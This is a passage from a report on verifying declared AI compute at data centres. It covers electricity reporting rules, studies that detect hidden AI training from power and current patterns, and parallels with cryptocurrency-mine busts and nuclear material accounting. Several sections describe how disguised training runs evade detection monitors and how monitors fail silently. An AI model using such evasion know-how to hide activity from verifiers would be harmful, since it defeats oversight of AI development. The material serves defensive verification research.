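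### Who holds the readings

The utility has the most useful record for an outside check, because it bills the site from a meter at the grid connection. Before connecting, the operator also tells the utility its peak demand, but this figure does not show how the load will vary. Chinese grid companies often know less about a site than its size would suggest. According to Wang and colleagues, they tend to get involved only when a project needs a connection, and then rely on the operator's demand figure without seeing rack counts or cooling plans.

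Very little power data from working data centres is public. Most of the largest cloud companies publish one electricity total for the whole organisation, so Amazon's total could include its grocery stores. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major AI data centre operators, which found that only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's.

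Even national totals come mostly from models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimated US consumption from equipment shipments, the expected use of each device and simulations of cooling. A verifier would calculate a data centre's expected draw in the same way, but the national estimate has no meter reading to check it against. Published estimates of the world's data centre consumption in 2020 ranged from 196 to 1,200 terawatt-hours, so the method can give very different answers when its inputs are poor.

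Governments are starting to require more reporting from data centres. Wang and colleagues describe the European Union's rules, and Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) covers a new survey by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The other US measures in the table come from 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on the legal news site JD Supra.

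| Measure | Which sites | Who reports | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sustainability reporting | 500 kW and above | Operators | Binding since 2024 |
| EIA's data centre survey (Form EIA-872) | 1 MW of IT capacity and above | Operators | Proposed on 27 November, with comments open until 26 January 2027 |
| Change to EIA's Form 861 | Computing loads | Utilities | In a bill that Congress reportedly passed on 1 December |
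| Large-load register in PJM, the eastern US grid region | 50 MW and above | Utilities | Approved by the federal energy regulator |
| NERC standards for computing loads | 50 MW and above, supplied at 100 kilovolts or more | To be settled in the standards | Before the federal energy regulator |

The EU scheme is the most advanced, and covers sites as small as a few hundred H100s. Operators disclose their total energy use, their share of renewable energy and the efficiency of their cooling. However, Wang and colleagues criticise the reports for being periodic and aggregated, and for lacking consistent identifiers and a direct link to electricity meters. They would prefer a register that links each site's metered readings to its rated IT power, cooling type and rack count. Such a register would be very useful to a verifier, who would still need to know the number and type of AI chips.

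In March 2026, the US EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies, for which it identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). The questions included annual electricity use, PUE, on-site generation and details of the servers. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA promised a second round in at least three more states by the end of September, followed by a mandatory national survey (EIA, 2026).

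The proposed survey would go to about 1,400 data centres each year, beginning in 2027. EIA has not published the questions or said whether answers will be compulsory. It would collect the data under a 2018 confidentiality law and release only aggregates. That law reserves the data for statistical purposes, so an export-control officer or a treaty verifier could not simply ask EIA for a site's answers.

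The measures that rely on utilities look more promising for verification because the figures don't come from the party under suspicion. The PJM register will identify large loads, but at a threshold of 50 MW it would miss a site with 30,000 H100s, which needs about 46 MW at full load.

Maksimov argues that Congress should require data centres to report more than annual totals. Every data centre would give separate figures for IT equipment, cooling, power delivery and on-site generation, and AI sites would also distinguish training from inference. Maksimov also wants large loads to come under NERC's standards, so that their owners have to supply real-time consumption profiles. If Congress adopted all of this, the government would hold most of the power data that a verifier needs. But operators would still self-report much of it, and Maksimov suggests anonymising the data before publication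 to protect companies' secrets.

### Whether the records support a 5 or 1 per cent error

A verifier with only the public figures could not get the standard error down to 5 per cent. If the example site's load level is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, and its PUE anywhere from 1.2 to 1.5, the load level alone gives a standard error of about 8 per cent, the PUE alone about 6, and the two together about 10. The smallest detectable surplus would then be 41 MW, the draw of some 24,000 H100s at full power. Errors in the server overhead and in the draw of other equipment would increase it.

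With a year of trustworthy hourly readings from the site, the verifier could probably estimate the PUE to within 5 per cent, and perhaps much better. That would be enough for a fairly accurate ceiling, but the declared chips' power draw would still be 31 to 61 MW below it.

A prediction test avoids that problem only if the verifier knows the load level. Even with a perfect meter on the IT equipment and no other errors, a verifier checking a site with an average load of 70 per cent would have to estimate that load to within 3.5 percentage points to keep the error to 5 per cent, and to within 0.7 points to keep it to 1 per cent. Epoch AI's range is 20 points wide. More electricity reporting of the kind the EU and EIA have planned would not narrow that range for a particular site, because a busy fleet can use as much electricity in a year as a larger, less busy one.

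## Experiments that read the pattern of power over time

Different jobs make the chips' power draw rise and fall in different ways, so readings taken every second or faster, unlike an annual electricity total, can show what the chips are doing. Four studies published in 2026 tested how well a verifier could use these variations to recognise AI training.

Training draws power in an unusually regular pattern. A large run repeats the same step, often about once a second. In each step, all the chips process a batch of examples and work out how the model should change, which takes a lot of power. They then exchange results over the network and draw less while they wait. No chip can begin the next step until the slowest has finished, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together, and the site's meter can pick up the swing. Chips that answer users' requests are not synchronised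 in this way, because requests arrive at irregular times.

### Simulating a site's power

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in readings from a single meter for a whole site. They simulated the readings because operators keep real ones private.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated training runs with a model that Ko and Zhu published in 2025 to study grid stability. Each simulated run has a base rate of 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second (hertz, Hz). The high-power phase takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each step, and power falls by about 30 per cent in the low-power phase. Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in the rate because real runs speed up and slow down, for example when one overheating chip delays the rest.

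Ko and Zhu had no model of power draw during inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built one. It combines a steady average load with irregular fluctuations from generating text and short bursts from reading prompts. They made the fluctuations large to make training harder to distinguish from inference.

Each simulated site runs one large job, which accounts for 90 per cent of the AI equipment's peak power. Four small training runs share another 5 per cent, and four fine-tuning runs, which adapt existing models, share the remaining 5 per cent. The large job is either training or inference, and the verifier has to determine which it is from the meter readings alone.

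### Following the rhythm

The obvious test is to look for a single sharp peak in the signal's frequency spectrum. If the rhythm drifts, though, the peak spreads out and disappears. Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which follows a faint tone as its pitch changes. For a five-minute recording, it works like this:

1. Subtract the average power, leaving only the variation.
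2. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
3. In each frame, measure the strength of the variation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The *contrast* of a frequency is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the frame's median strength.
4. Draw a path through the frames by choosing one frequency in each. The path gains the contrast of every frequency it passes through and loses one point for each place it moves up or down the list of frequencies.
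5. Find the path with the highest total and compare its score with a threshold.

> Score = (sum of the contrasts − number of places moved) ÷ number of frames

The Viterbi algorithm, a standard technique, finds the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths without trying them all. Training scores highly because each frame has a strong frequency close to the one in the frame before. In inference, the strongest frequencies change sharply between frames, so a path that follows them loses points. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

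Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of simulated sites without a large training run would exceed it. The tracker detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, and all of them when the drift was moderate. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98 per cent of runs with no drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift.

Detection held up when the meter took two readings a second (2 Hz) but fell to 33 per cent at one. Each reading also has to average power over no more than half a second, because a full second covers a whole cycle of a 1 Hz rhythm and the high and low phases cancel out. The 2 Hz rate was enough only because the simulated meter didn't filter out fast variations before sampling. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 Hz.

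These sampling rates are modest for a measuring instrument but much higher than those of ordinary billing meters. Parshall reports that about 85 per cent of US commercial meters are smart meters that record every 15 minutes or every hour. Power accounting could use those readings, but they are too infrequent to show the training rhythm.

### From five minutes to a day

With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into a single verdict for the whole run.

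For each window, the verifier finds *p*, the share of training-free windows that score at least as high, and converts it into a factor:

> Factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A score in the top 1 per cent gives a factor of five, and a middling score gives a factor of about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the factors as the day goes on and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000. If the windows at an honest site are independent of one another, the chance of a false alarm stays below one in 1,000 however long the verifier watches. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, which is consistent with that limit.

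Disguising training lowers some of the detection rates. Kimpson and colleagues tried 46 settings of various disguises, and the tracker still found at least 95 per cent of runs in 43 of them. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but it worked less well over longer periods. The combined test caught 44 per cent of these runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so watching for longer would not have helped.

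In an experiment with a small language model of 30 million parameters, this disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93 per cent. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model, which has many thousands of times more parameters.

Power draw at honest sites can also have a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including inference requests that arrive at regular intervals and a chip's power controller switching up and down. Their detection rules labelled all five as training at least 97 per cent of the time. A verifier could keep a list of the known rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but would need access to the site's hardware to compile it.

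All the detection rates come from simulations, which is the biggest weakness. Ko and Zhu took their training figures from published measurements, but nobody has checked the inference model against recordings. A single chip is a poor substitute for a site, because it never has to wait for other chips. On one A100, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts out of about 370. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure many chips with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment.

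### Measurements on real chips

The other three studies took readings from individual chips on real hardware. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded changes in the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and matrix multiplication. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training.

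A program then sorted the recordings into AI and non-AI work, and the AI work into training and inference. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not seen before, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "training". The most recognisable part of training was the model update at the end of each step, because the chip is then moving data and draws less power.

A slower probe may be enough. Accuracy was still 95 per cent with about 38,000 readings a second, though that rate is thousands of times faster than the site meter's in the simulations. The inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, so the 97 per cent figure does not measure accuracy for chips that are generating text, which is much of what a chatbot service does.

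Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of disguised training. A version of the program trained on other disguises caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings that used three unfamiliar disguises, but between 48 and 88 per cent of those that used the fourth. An extra rule designed for that disguise raised the figure to at least 98 per cent.

In November, Kimpson (2026) tried the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The monitor learns what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flags anything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, using a 168-million-parameter language model. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

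The monitor examines current in five-second windows and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows look unfamiliar. On the test day, the recordings contained 192 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Four were still under way when a recording ended. The monitor detected all of the other 188, typically within three seconds, though an alarm was already on when 47 of them began.

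It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the test shows little about false alarms on a busy chip. Even at that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, which is far too many.

The monitor also depends on its reference, the set of recordings that define normal work. Kimpson found two ways in which a bad reference can make it fail:

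- **Visible failure.** When the reference left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. It was useless, but the verifier could see that something was wrong.
- **Silent failure.** The reference has two parts, one for learning what normal work looks like and one for setting the alarm threshold. When idling was in the second part but missing from the first, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. Training that found its way into the reference could have a similar effect.

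The absence of flags therefore doesn't prove that a chip is running only declared work, because the monitor may be faulty. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor with work known to be training. In such a test, the working monitor flagged all the ordinary training and the faulty one flagged 0.17 per cent. But the test can miss subtler faults, because ordinary training is easier to detect than some hidden training. The verifier also has to watch the reference being made and record it over several days. When the reference came from a few minutes of text generation on one day, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days.

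Kimpson also tried Gargiulo and Kulp's method on the new recordings. A version that had learned from examples of disguised training flagged every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. A version without those examples flagged only 2 per cent of these windows but missed one of the disguised runs entirely. The two studies used different recording equipment, which may explain part of this, but a program that was 97 per cent accurate in its original study may do much worse on other recordings.

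Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors and counters built into Nvidia chips instead of an external probe. They recorded power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of the other work as training.

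When Rahman and Tajdari trained the program on eight types of chip and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99 per cent accurate every time on undisguised work. When it learned from only one consumer chip, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 per cent. Unfamiliar disguises also lowered the detection rate, to 43 per cent in the hardest case.

The larger problem is that the readings pass through software the operator controls, so the operator could replace them with false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say the method needs tamper-resistant sensors, signed data and protected monitoring software. An outside meter can also help. In their tests on a desktop computer, some disguised runs made the rest of the machine use over 100 watts more than usual, which a plug-in power meter recorded but the chip's sensors missed. Their largest tests used eight chips in one server, so the results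 don't show how the method would perform on a run spread across thousands of servers.

### Recognising work is not counting chips

None of the four studies was designed to count chips, and most of their methods discard the average power draw, which power accounting depends on.

| Study | Hardware | Readings per second | Use of the average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site with one meter | 20 (2 is enough) | Subtracted at the start |
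| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | About 10 million | The probe can't measure it |
| Kimpson | One H200 | About 200,000 | The probe can't measure it |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip types, up to eight chips at once | 1 | Helps separate AI from non-AI work |

If the operator of the example site added 10,000 undeclared H100s to a training run on its 100,000 declared ones, the power draw of all 110,000 chips would rise and fall together. The swing in the site's power would grow by about a tenth, but the tracker's score would barely change because the tracker compares each frequency with the others in the same frame. If the site had declared that it was training, the verifier would already expect a rhythm.

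To find the size of a run, the verifier has to go back to total energy, which has its own limits. In their companion study of hidden computation, Kimpson and colleagues estimated how much undeclared work an energy reading could fail to reveal on one A100, even when the verifier knew the number format of the declared work. The worst case was somewhere between 41 and 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity. (It can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster format.)

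A small group of undeclared chips may not stand out even if its power draw follows a distinct pattern. The 5,000 extra H100s that worry Scher and Thiergart would be about 5 per cent of the chips at the example site. In the simulations, the four small training runs together used 5 per cent of the power, and Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold to treat them as normal background. Their tests show that one meter can detect a training run that dominates a site's power draw, which is much easier than detecting a small group of chips.

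Pattern reading is most useful at a site that has declared only inference. A strong training rhythm there would be good evidence of undeclared training, on either declared or undeclared chips. Power accounting would miss training on declared chips, but it is better suited to detecting undeclared chips that do the same kind of work as the declared ones, because their power draw has no unusual pattern.

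The pattern can also help check the chip count, because knowing what the chips are running narrows the range of power they should draw. Knowing only that they are training narrows it very little. Two of the training jobs that Latif and colleagues measured would differ by about 40 MW across 100,000 H100s. A monitor like Kimpson's could narrow the range further by giving the verifier some confidence that the chips are running the specific job the operator declared. The verifier could then base the expected draw on what that job draws on trusted hardware. But Kimpson tested one probe on one chip, and a site would need a great many probes or a trustworthy way of choosing which chips to sample.

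Changes in power draw over time might also reveal chips being switched on. Parshall compared two electricity meters on either side of a transformer at the California Institute of Technology. Each had a rated accuracy of 0.5 per cent, but after calibration against each other they agreed to within about 0.02 per cent of the load. A meter can therefore measure a change much more accurately than the total. At the example site's 153 MW, 0.02 per cent is 31 kW, the draw of about 20 H100s. In practice, the declared chips would hide such a small change, since one large job starting or stopping can move the load by tens of megawatts. The method might work if the operator carelessly switched on undeclared chips while the declared ones were idle.

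No one appears to have published a field test that checks power accounting against a physical count at a real site. Parshall suggests that grid readings combined with monitoring inside declared facilities could set tight limits on hidden chips, but leaves this to future work. A convincing test would need a site whose operator adds a known number of servers without telling the analysts when or how many. Until someone runs one, the detection limits for undeclared chips are calculations. The high accuracies in these four studies do not measure how well power accounting detects such chips.

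## Earlier cases of finding undeclared activity through meters and material balances

Power accounting has had no field test, so the closest evidence comes from other areas where authorities have long used meters and material balances to look for undeclared activity. Electricity companies have found thousands of illegal cryptocurrency mines, and nuclear inspectors have spent decades checking whether plutonium stocks match the records.

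### Hidden cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency miners run specialised computers day and night to earn newly issued coins such as bitcoin. Electricity is one of their main costs, so some steal it, and the missing electricity can reveal them.

In the Chinese city of Tianjin, a rise in *line loss* led investigators to a bitcoin mining operation. Line loss is the difference between the electricity a utility sends down a line and the total its customers' meters record. Some loss is normal because wires heat up. According to the South China Morning Post's *Tianjin police seize 600 bitcoin mining computers*, the loss on one line suddenly rose to as much as 28 per cent. Investigators found that someone had short-circuited the junction box of a customer's meter, and police seized 600 mining computers.

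A larger case in Zhenjiang, Jiangsu province, began in a similar way. *Jiangsu Police Bust Crypto Collective That Stole USD2.9 Million in Electricity* (Xu, 2019) reports that in March 2019 the power company told police about several buildings that had low meter readings but had been consuming vast amounts of electricity since 2018. The company presumably knew this from its own measurements upstream, but could not find the cause. After a two-month investigation, police arrested 22 people and seized about 4,000 machines, which the gang kept in nine rented factories, according to Global Times' *Chinese police seize 4,000 Bitcoin mining computers over electricity theft* (2019). The abnormal consumption had gone on for between two and fifteen months before the company called the police.

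Across Malaysia, cryptocurrency miners used electricity illegally at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025, costing the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, RM4.57 billion (more than $1 billion), according to Eng's *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*. ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that 75,578 machines were seized in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid. In the state of Sarawak, the local utility traced a mine after power cuts and after consumption surged to more than three times the standard level, according to the Sarawak Tribune.

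Unusual electricity use can reveal a cryptocurrency mine even when someone has tampered with the meter. In August 2026, police found 11 mining machines in a garage in Pikino, a village near Moscow (Ишшуев, 2026, *Майнинг-ферму рядом с Зеленоградом нашли по аномальному расходу электричества*). Someone had altered the meter to miss part of the consumption, but the garage still used enough electricity to prompt a check.

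### False leads and missed mines

There is little evidence on how often a suspicious reading turns out to be innocent. Digital Money Box's *Malaysia Seizes 1,720 Bitcoin Mining Machines in Electricity Theft Crackdown* reports that police in one operation inspected 75 premises and found Bitcoin mines in 30. Public complaints had prompted the search, so the 45 premises without mines do not give a false-alarm rate for meters.

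Many mines were found without meter data. Sarawak's utility found three sites with 55 machines through earlier cases and a report from the public (Sarawak Energy, 2025). Its technicians found another during routine work, in an abandoned house where cables bypassed the meter to power three machines, according to Sarawak Energy's *Illegal Crypto Mining Operation Busted in Abandoned Marudi House* (2025). Iran International reports that a mine in Iran was discovered after it lowered the voltage across its neighbourhood and residents complained.

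Iran's figures also give a rough idea of how many mines escape detection. Fortune (2021) reported that 85 per cent of the country's mining was unlicensed and that the government was enlisting spies to look for machines in homes and mosques. The authorities have seized 240,000 illegal machines, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount*. An official at Tavanir, the state grid company, estimated that about 700,000 were still running and drawing around 2,000 MW (Iran International). If both numbers are right, the campaign has found about a quarter of the illegal machines. The head of Tehran province's electricity company put the number still running at 427,000, according to the news agency WANA, which would raise the share to slightly more than a third. Both shares are guesses because nobody can count the machines that haven't been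 found.

### Why a data centre is a harder place to look

The mines in these cases were usually in homes, garages or small factories, where normal power use is low enough that even a modest cryptocurrency mine stands out. WANA reports that the authorities found 104 illegal mines in Tehran province, with 1,465 machines drawing about 3,359 kW in total. That is about 32 kW per mine, while a home typically averages around 1 kW. A constant load all night is also unusual in a house, though it is normal in a data centre.

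The Zhenjiang mine would have been hard to notice at a large AI site, even though police called it by far the province's largest case of its kind by the amount of electricity stolen (TechNode, 2019). Xu says a mining machine uses 25 to 30 kilowatts a day, evidently meaning kilowatt-hours, which is slightly more than 1 kW on average. All 4,000 machines would then have drawn 4 to 5 MW. That load would add only about 3 per cent to the example site's power draw, which is no more than the smallest surplus the verifier could detect with a 1 per cent standard error.

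Detection in the Chinese cases also depended on the electricity being stolen. Comparing the power entering a line with the total on customers' meters reveals electricity that bypasses a meter, just as a grid meter can reveal a cable that bypasses the rack meters. But a company that can afford thousands of AI chips has little reason to steal electricity, and if it pays for all its power through an accurate meter, the two totals match even when some of the chips are undeclared.

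The closest parallel to power accounting would be a licensed cryptocurrency mine that held more machines than its licence allowed, but none of the cases above is of that kind. Fortune reported that Iran had 50 licensed mining centres in 2021, which together used 209 MW.

The size of the metered group also matters at a data centre. If the 600 Tianjin machines drew slightly more than 1 kW each and accounted for most of the line loss, the whole line carried only 2 or 3 MW. The same machines would add less than half a per cent to the power draw of the example site. Tenaga is now testing meters on the transformers that supply small groups of customers, where stolen power makes up a larger share of the total. Sub-metering a data centre helps a verifier for the same reason.

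### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors use a more formal kind of balance. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the IAEA, check that nobody has diverted any of it to weapons. Each plant keeps books of what it receives and ships, and periodically measures what it actually holds. Inspectors check the books and take their own measurements and samples. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines *material unaccounted for*, or MUF, as the difference between the books and the measured stock:

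> MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − final stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg, its books show 110 kg. If it then measures 107 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

Where inspectors can count separate items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. Plants that handle powders and liquids, such as plutonium plants, rarely get zero, because every measurement has some error and material can stick to the equipment. AI chips are separate items, so an inspector who counts them can expect the total to match the declaration exactly. A verifier who estimates the number from electricity use has to allow for measurement error, as inspectors do at a plutonium plant.

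The errors in the four terms combine into a standard error for the MUF. The IAEA expects this to be 0.2 per cent of the material in the balance at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 per cent at a reprocessing plant that extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and 25 per cent at a waste store, whose contents are much harder to measure. Inspectors usually set the alarm threshold at three standard errors, according to the course slides *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant that had diverted no material would exceed that threshold about once in 740 balances.

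The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. Suppose a plant processes 800 kg a year and draws up one material balance for the year, with a standard error of 1 per cent, or 8 kg. If the alarm threshold is three standard errors, or 24 kg, someone who took 8 kg would have only about a 2 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. The loss would have to reach 37 kg, more than four significant quantities, for the chance to be 95 per cent. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), which means taking an amount small enough to pass for measurement error.

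If a verifier of AI chips used the same threshold, the smallest detectable surplus at the example site, with a 5 per cent standard error, would rise from 25 MW to about 36 MW, or some 23,000 H100s.

### The missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003 Japan's government announced that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than expected. The plant had processed 1,003 tons of spent fuel and extracted 6.9 tons of plutonium, according to The Japan Times (2003), so the gap was about 3 per cent. It was also nearly 26 times the 8 kg that the International Atomic Energy Agency counts as a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly enough for one nuclear weapon.

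The gap was strictly a *shipper/receiver difference* rather than MUF. The nuclear power stations that shipped the spent fuel had used a computer model to calculate how much plutonium it contained, and the plant measured the plutonium after dissolving the fuel. Power accounting also compares a model's prediction with a measurement, so Tokai is a closer parallel than an ordinary MUF would be.

The government, the IAEA and the plant's operator traced 147 kg of the missing plutonium. The science ministry's report, 文部科学省's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), gives this breakdown:

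| What explained the gap | Amount | How investigators established it |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium in filter-washing liquid, which went to the waste tanks without passing through the measuring tank | 106 kg | Improved analysis of the waste |
| Radioactive decay between the power station and the measurement | 29 kg | A calculation that nobody had made for the years before 1994 |
| Plutonium stuck to discarded fuel cladding | 12 kg | A neutron detector developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US |
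| Errors in the reactor model and the measurements | 59 kg | The remainder |

The ministry judged the remaining 59 kg, or 0.9 per cent of the plutonium processed, to be reasonable given the errors involved, and the IAEA confirmed the revised figures. But 59 kg is more than seven times the quantity of concern. The plant processed about 275 kg in an average year, so with a 1 per cent standard error the alarm threshold would have been slightly over 8 kg, and a loss of 8 kg in a single year could have gone unnoticed.

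Most of the original gap came from systematic errors. Random errors with a standard error of 1 per cent each year would have partly cancelled, leaving a standard error of only about 14 kg after 25 years. But the accounts repeatedly left out the same flows and losses, much as a verifier who uses the wrong PUE makes the same error every month.

The corrections took years, but the IAEA estimates that a state would need only one to three weeks to turn pure plutonium compounds into bomb components. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 on random sampling of the liquid waste, and that by 1998 the samples had shown that the operator's figures were wrong. The final correction came in April 2003, and the ministry acknowledged that it had taken too long.

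Besides the balance, the ministry cited surveillance, inspections and checks of the plant's design as evidence that nobody had diverted plutonium. Britain's Sellafield plant raised similar doubts. Its plutonium accounts were short by nearly 66 pounds (30 kg), and the UK Atomic Energy Authority described the gap as within international standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*.

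### How chips differ from plutonium

Inspectors can weigh plutonium long after it enters a plant, because it persists. Apart from what decays, at a known rate, all of it must still be in the plant or have gone elsewhere. At Tokai, investigators could return to the waste tanks and find plutonium that the accounts had missed years earlier. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that officials found another 154 pounds (70 kg) at Tokai in 1994, as dust inside 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line.

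Power readings can reveal a chip only while it is running. If a site shows an unexplained surplus of 10 MW in March and the operator unplugs the equipment in April, later readings can't show what it was. A server's power draw also depends on its workload, whereas a kilogram of plutonium weighs the same whatever the plant is doing. The line-loss check works because electricity has to balance from one meter to the next. Chip count and power draw have no such fixed relationship, so the verifier has to rely on a model, as the power stations did for their spent fuel.

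A nuclear balance tests whether declared material is still where it should be, while power accounting uses a balance to find chips that were never declared. To look for undeclared nuclear material, the IAEA relies largely on other methods, such as short-notice visits and environmental samples.

Nuclear inspectors have an agreed figure for how much material is cause for concern. The standard safeguards agreement left its key terms undefined, and the IAEA's advisers spent several years trying to put numbers on them, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. They had to consider how much material mattered, how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, how likely detection should be, and how many false alarms were acceptable. States have not agreed on equivalent numbers for AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart's figure of 5,000 chips is their own suggestion.

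Technical evidence alone may not settle how many inspections are enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. In Daley's view, each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

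## Combining power metering with inspections

Governments that agreed on how often inspectors may visit an AI data centre would still have to decide what the inspectors do there, and how the verifier keeps watch after they leave. Power meters could help with both. No state has accepted such a scheme, but Scher and Thiergart and Baker and colleagues describe most of the pieces. The order below is an inference from their proposals:

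1. The operator registers each AI chip by type, serial number and position, and inspectors check the count.
2. The verifier installs and seals meters on every source of power.
3. While the count is fresh, the two sides agree on a baseline, meaning what the site draws when the declared chips run known jobs.
4. The meters run continuously, and the verifier compares the readings with the baseline.
5. If a surplus appears, the verifier asks the operator to explain it, and takes stronger steps only if the answer is unsatisfactory.

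### Counting the chips at the start

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check whether a random sample of registered chips are at their registered locations. This can show that declared chips are present, but it can't reveal undeclared ones, because they aren't in the registry. To find those, inspectors have to pick rack positions at random from a floor plan and compare the chips there with the registry.

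If the operator of the example site added 5,000 undeclared H100s in ordinary racks of 32, they would fill 157 of about 3,280 racks. Inspectors who opened 60 racks at random would have roughly a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 157. At five minutes a rack, this would take five hours, compared with more than 270 hours for a full count. But if the extra chips were in a room that the floor plan shows as a storeroom, the sample would miss them all, so inspectors also have to walk the whole building.

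Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined cheat can get around basic serial numbers, and smugglers have already copied them from one server to another. A secret key inside the chip is harder to copy. The H100 has one, but outsiders can't be sure it would withstand an attack by a state. Harack and colleagues mention sticking glitter to each chip and photographing the pattern as a cheaper option for sites that inspectors rarely visit.

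### Metering everything that feeds the site

The quantity that the verifier needs is the site's whole consumption, wherever the power comes from:

> Site draw = grid supply + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging − power sold back to the grid

Colossus 1, xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how badly the first term alone can mislead. In May 2025 it was receiving only 150 MW from the grid for about 200,000 chips, and gas turbines on the site could have supplied the rest. At the example site's 1.53 kW per chip, 150 MW would run about 98,000 H100s. An operator in the same position could have declared 98,000 chips, half the true number, and the grid meter would have agreed. (xAI had no declaration to make, so this is only an illustration.)

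On-site ("behind-the-meter") power may become more common. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that governments consider supporting clean forms of it for data centres. A data centre with on-site power needs a separate sealed meter on each turbine, generator and solar array. A meter on the gas supply would give a rough check on the turbines' output.

A battery can hide a large load for a few hours, but it is a smaller problem for long-term totals because it has to recharge through a meter and wastes some energy each time. Verifiers should expect batteries at new sites, since Nvidia now has a programme that sets technical requirements for them at AI data centres (Vincent, 2026, *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint*).

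The meters also have to be protected from tampering by the operator. Baker and colleagues suggest packaging that shows signs of tampering, backed up by cameras. Packaging that prevents tampering would be better but is much harder to make. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that seals alone will stop a highly capable state any time soon, and assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards will watch the verification equipment as long as it is in use. Someone should also try to defeat the meters before a treaty depends on them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) that controls the test plan and must publish failures as well as successes.

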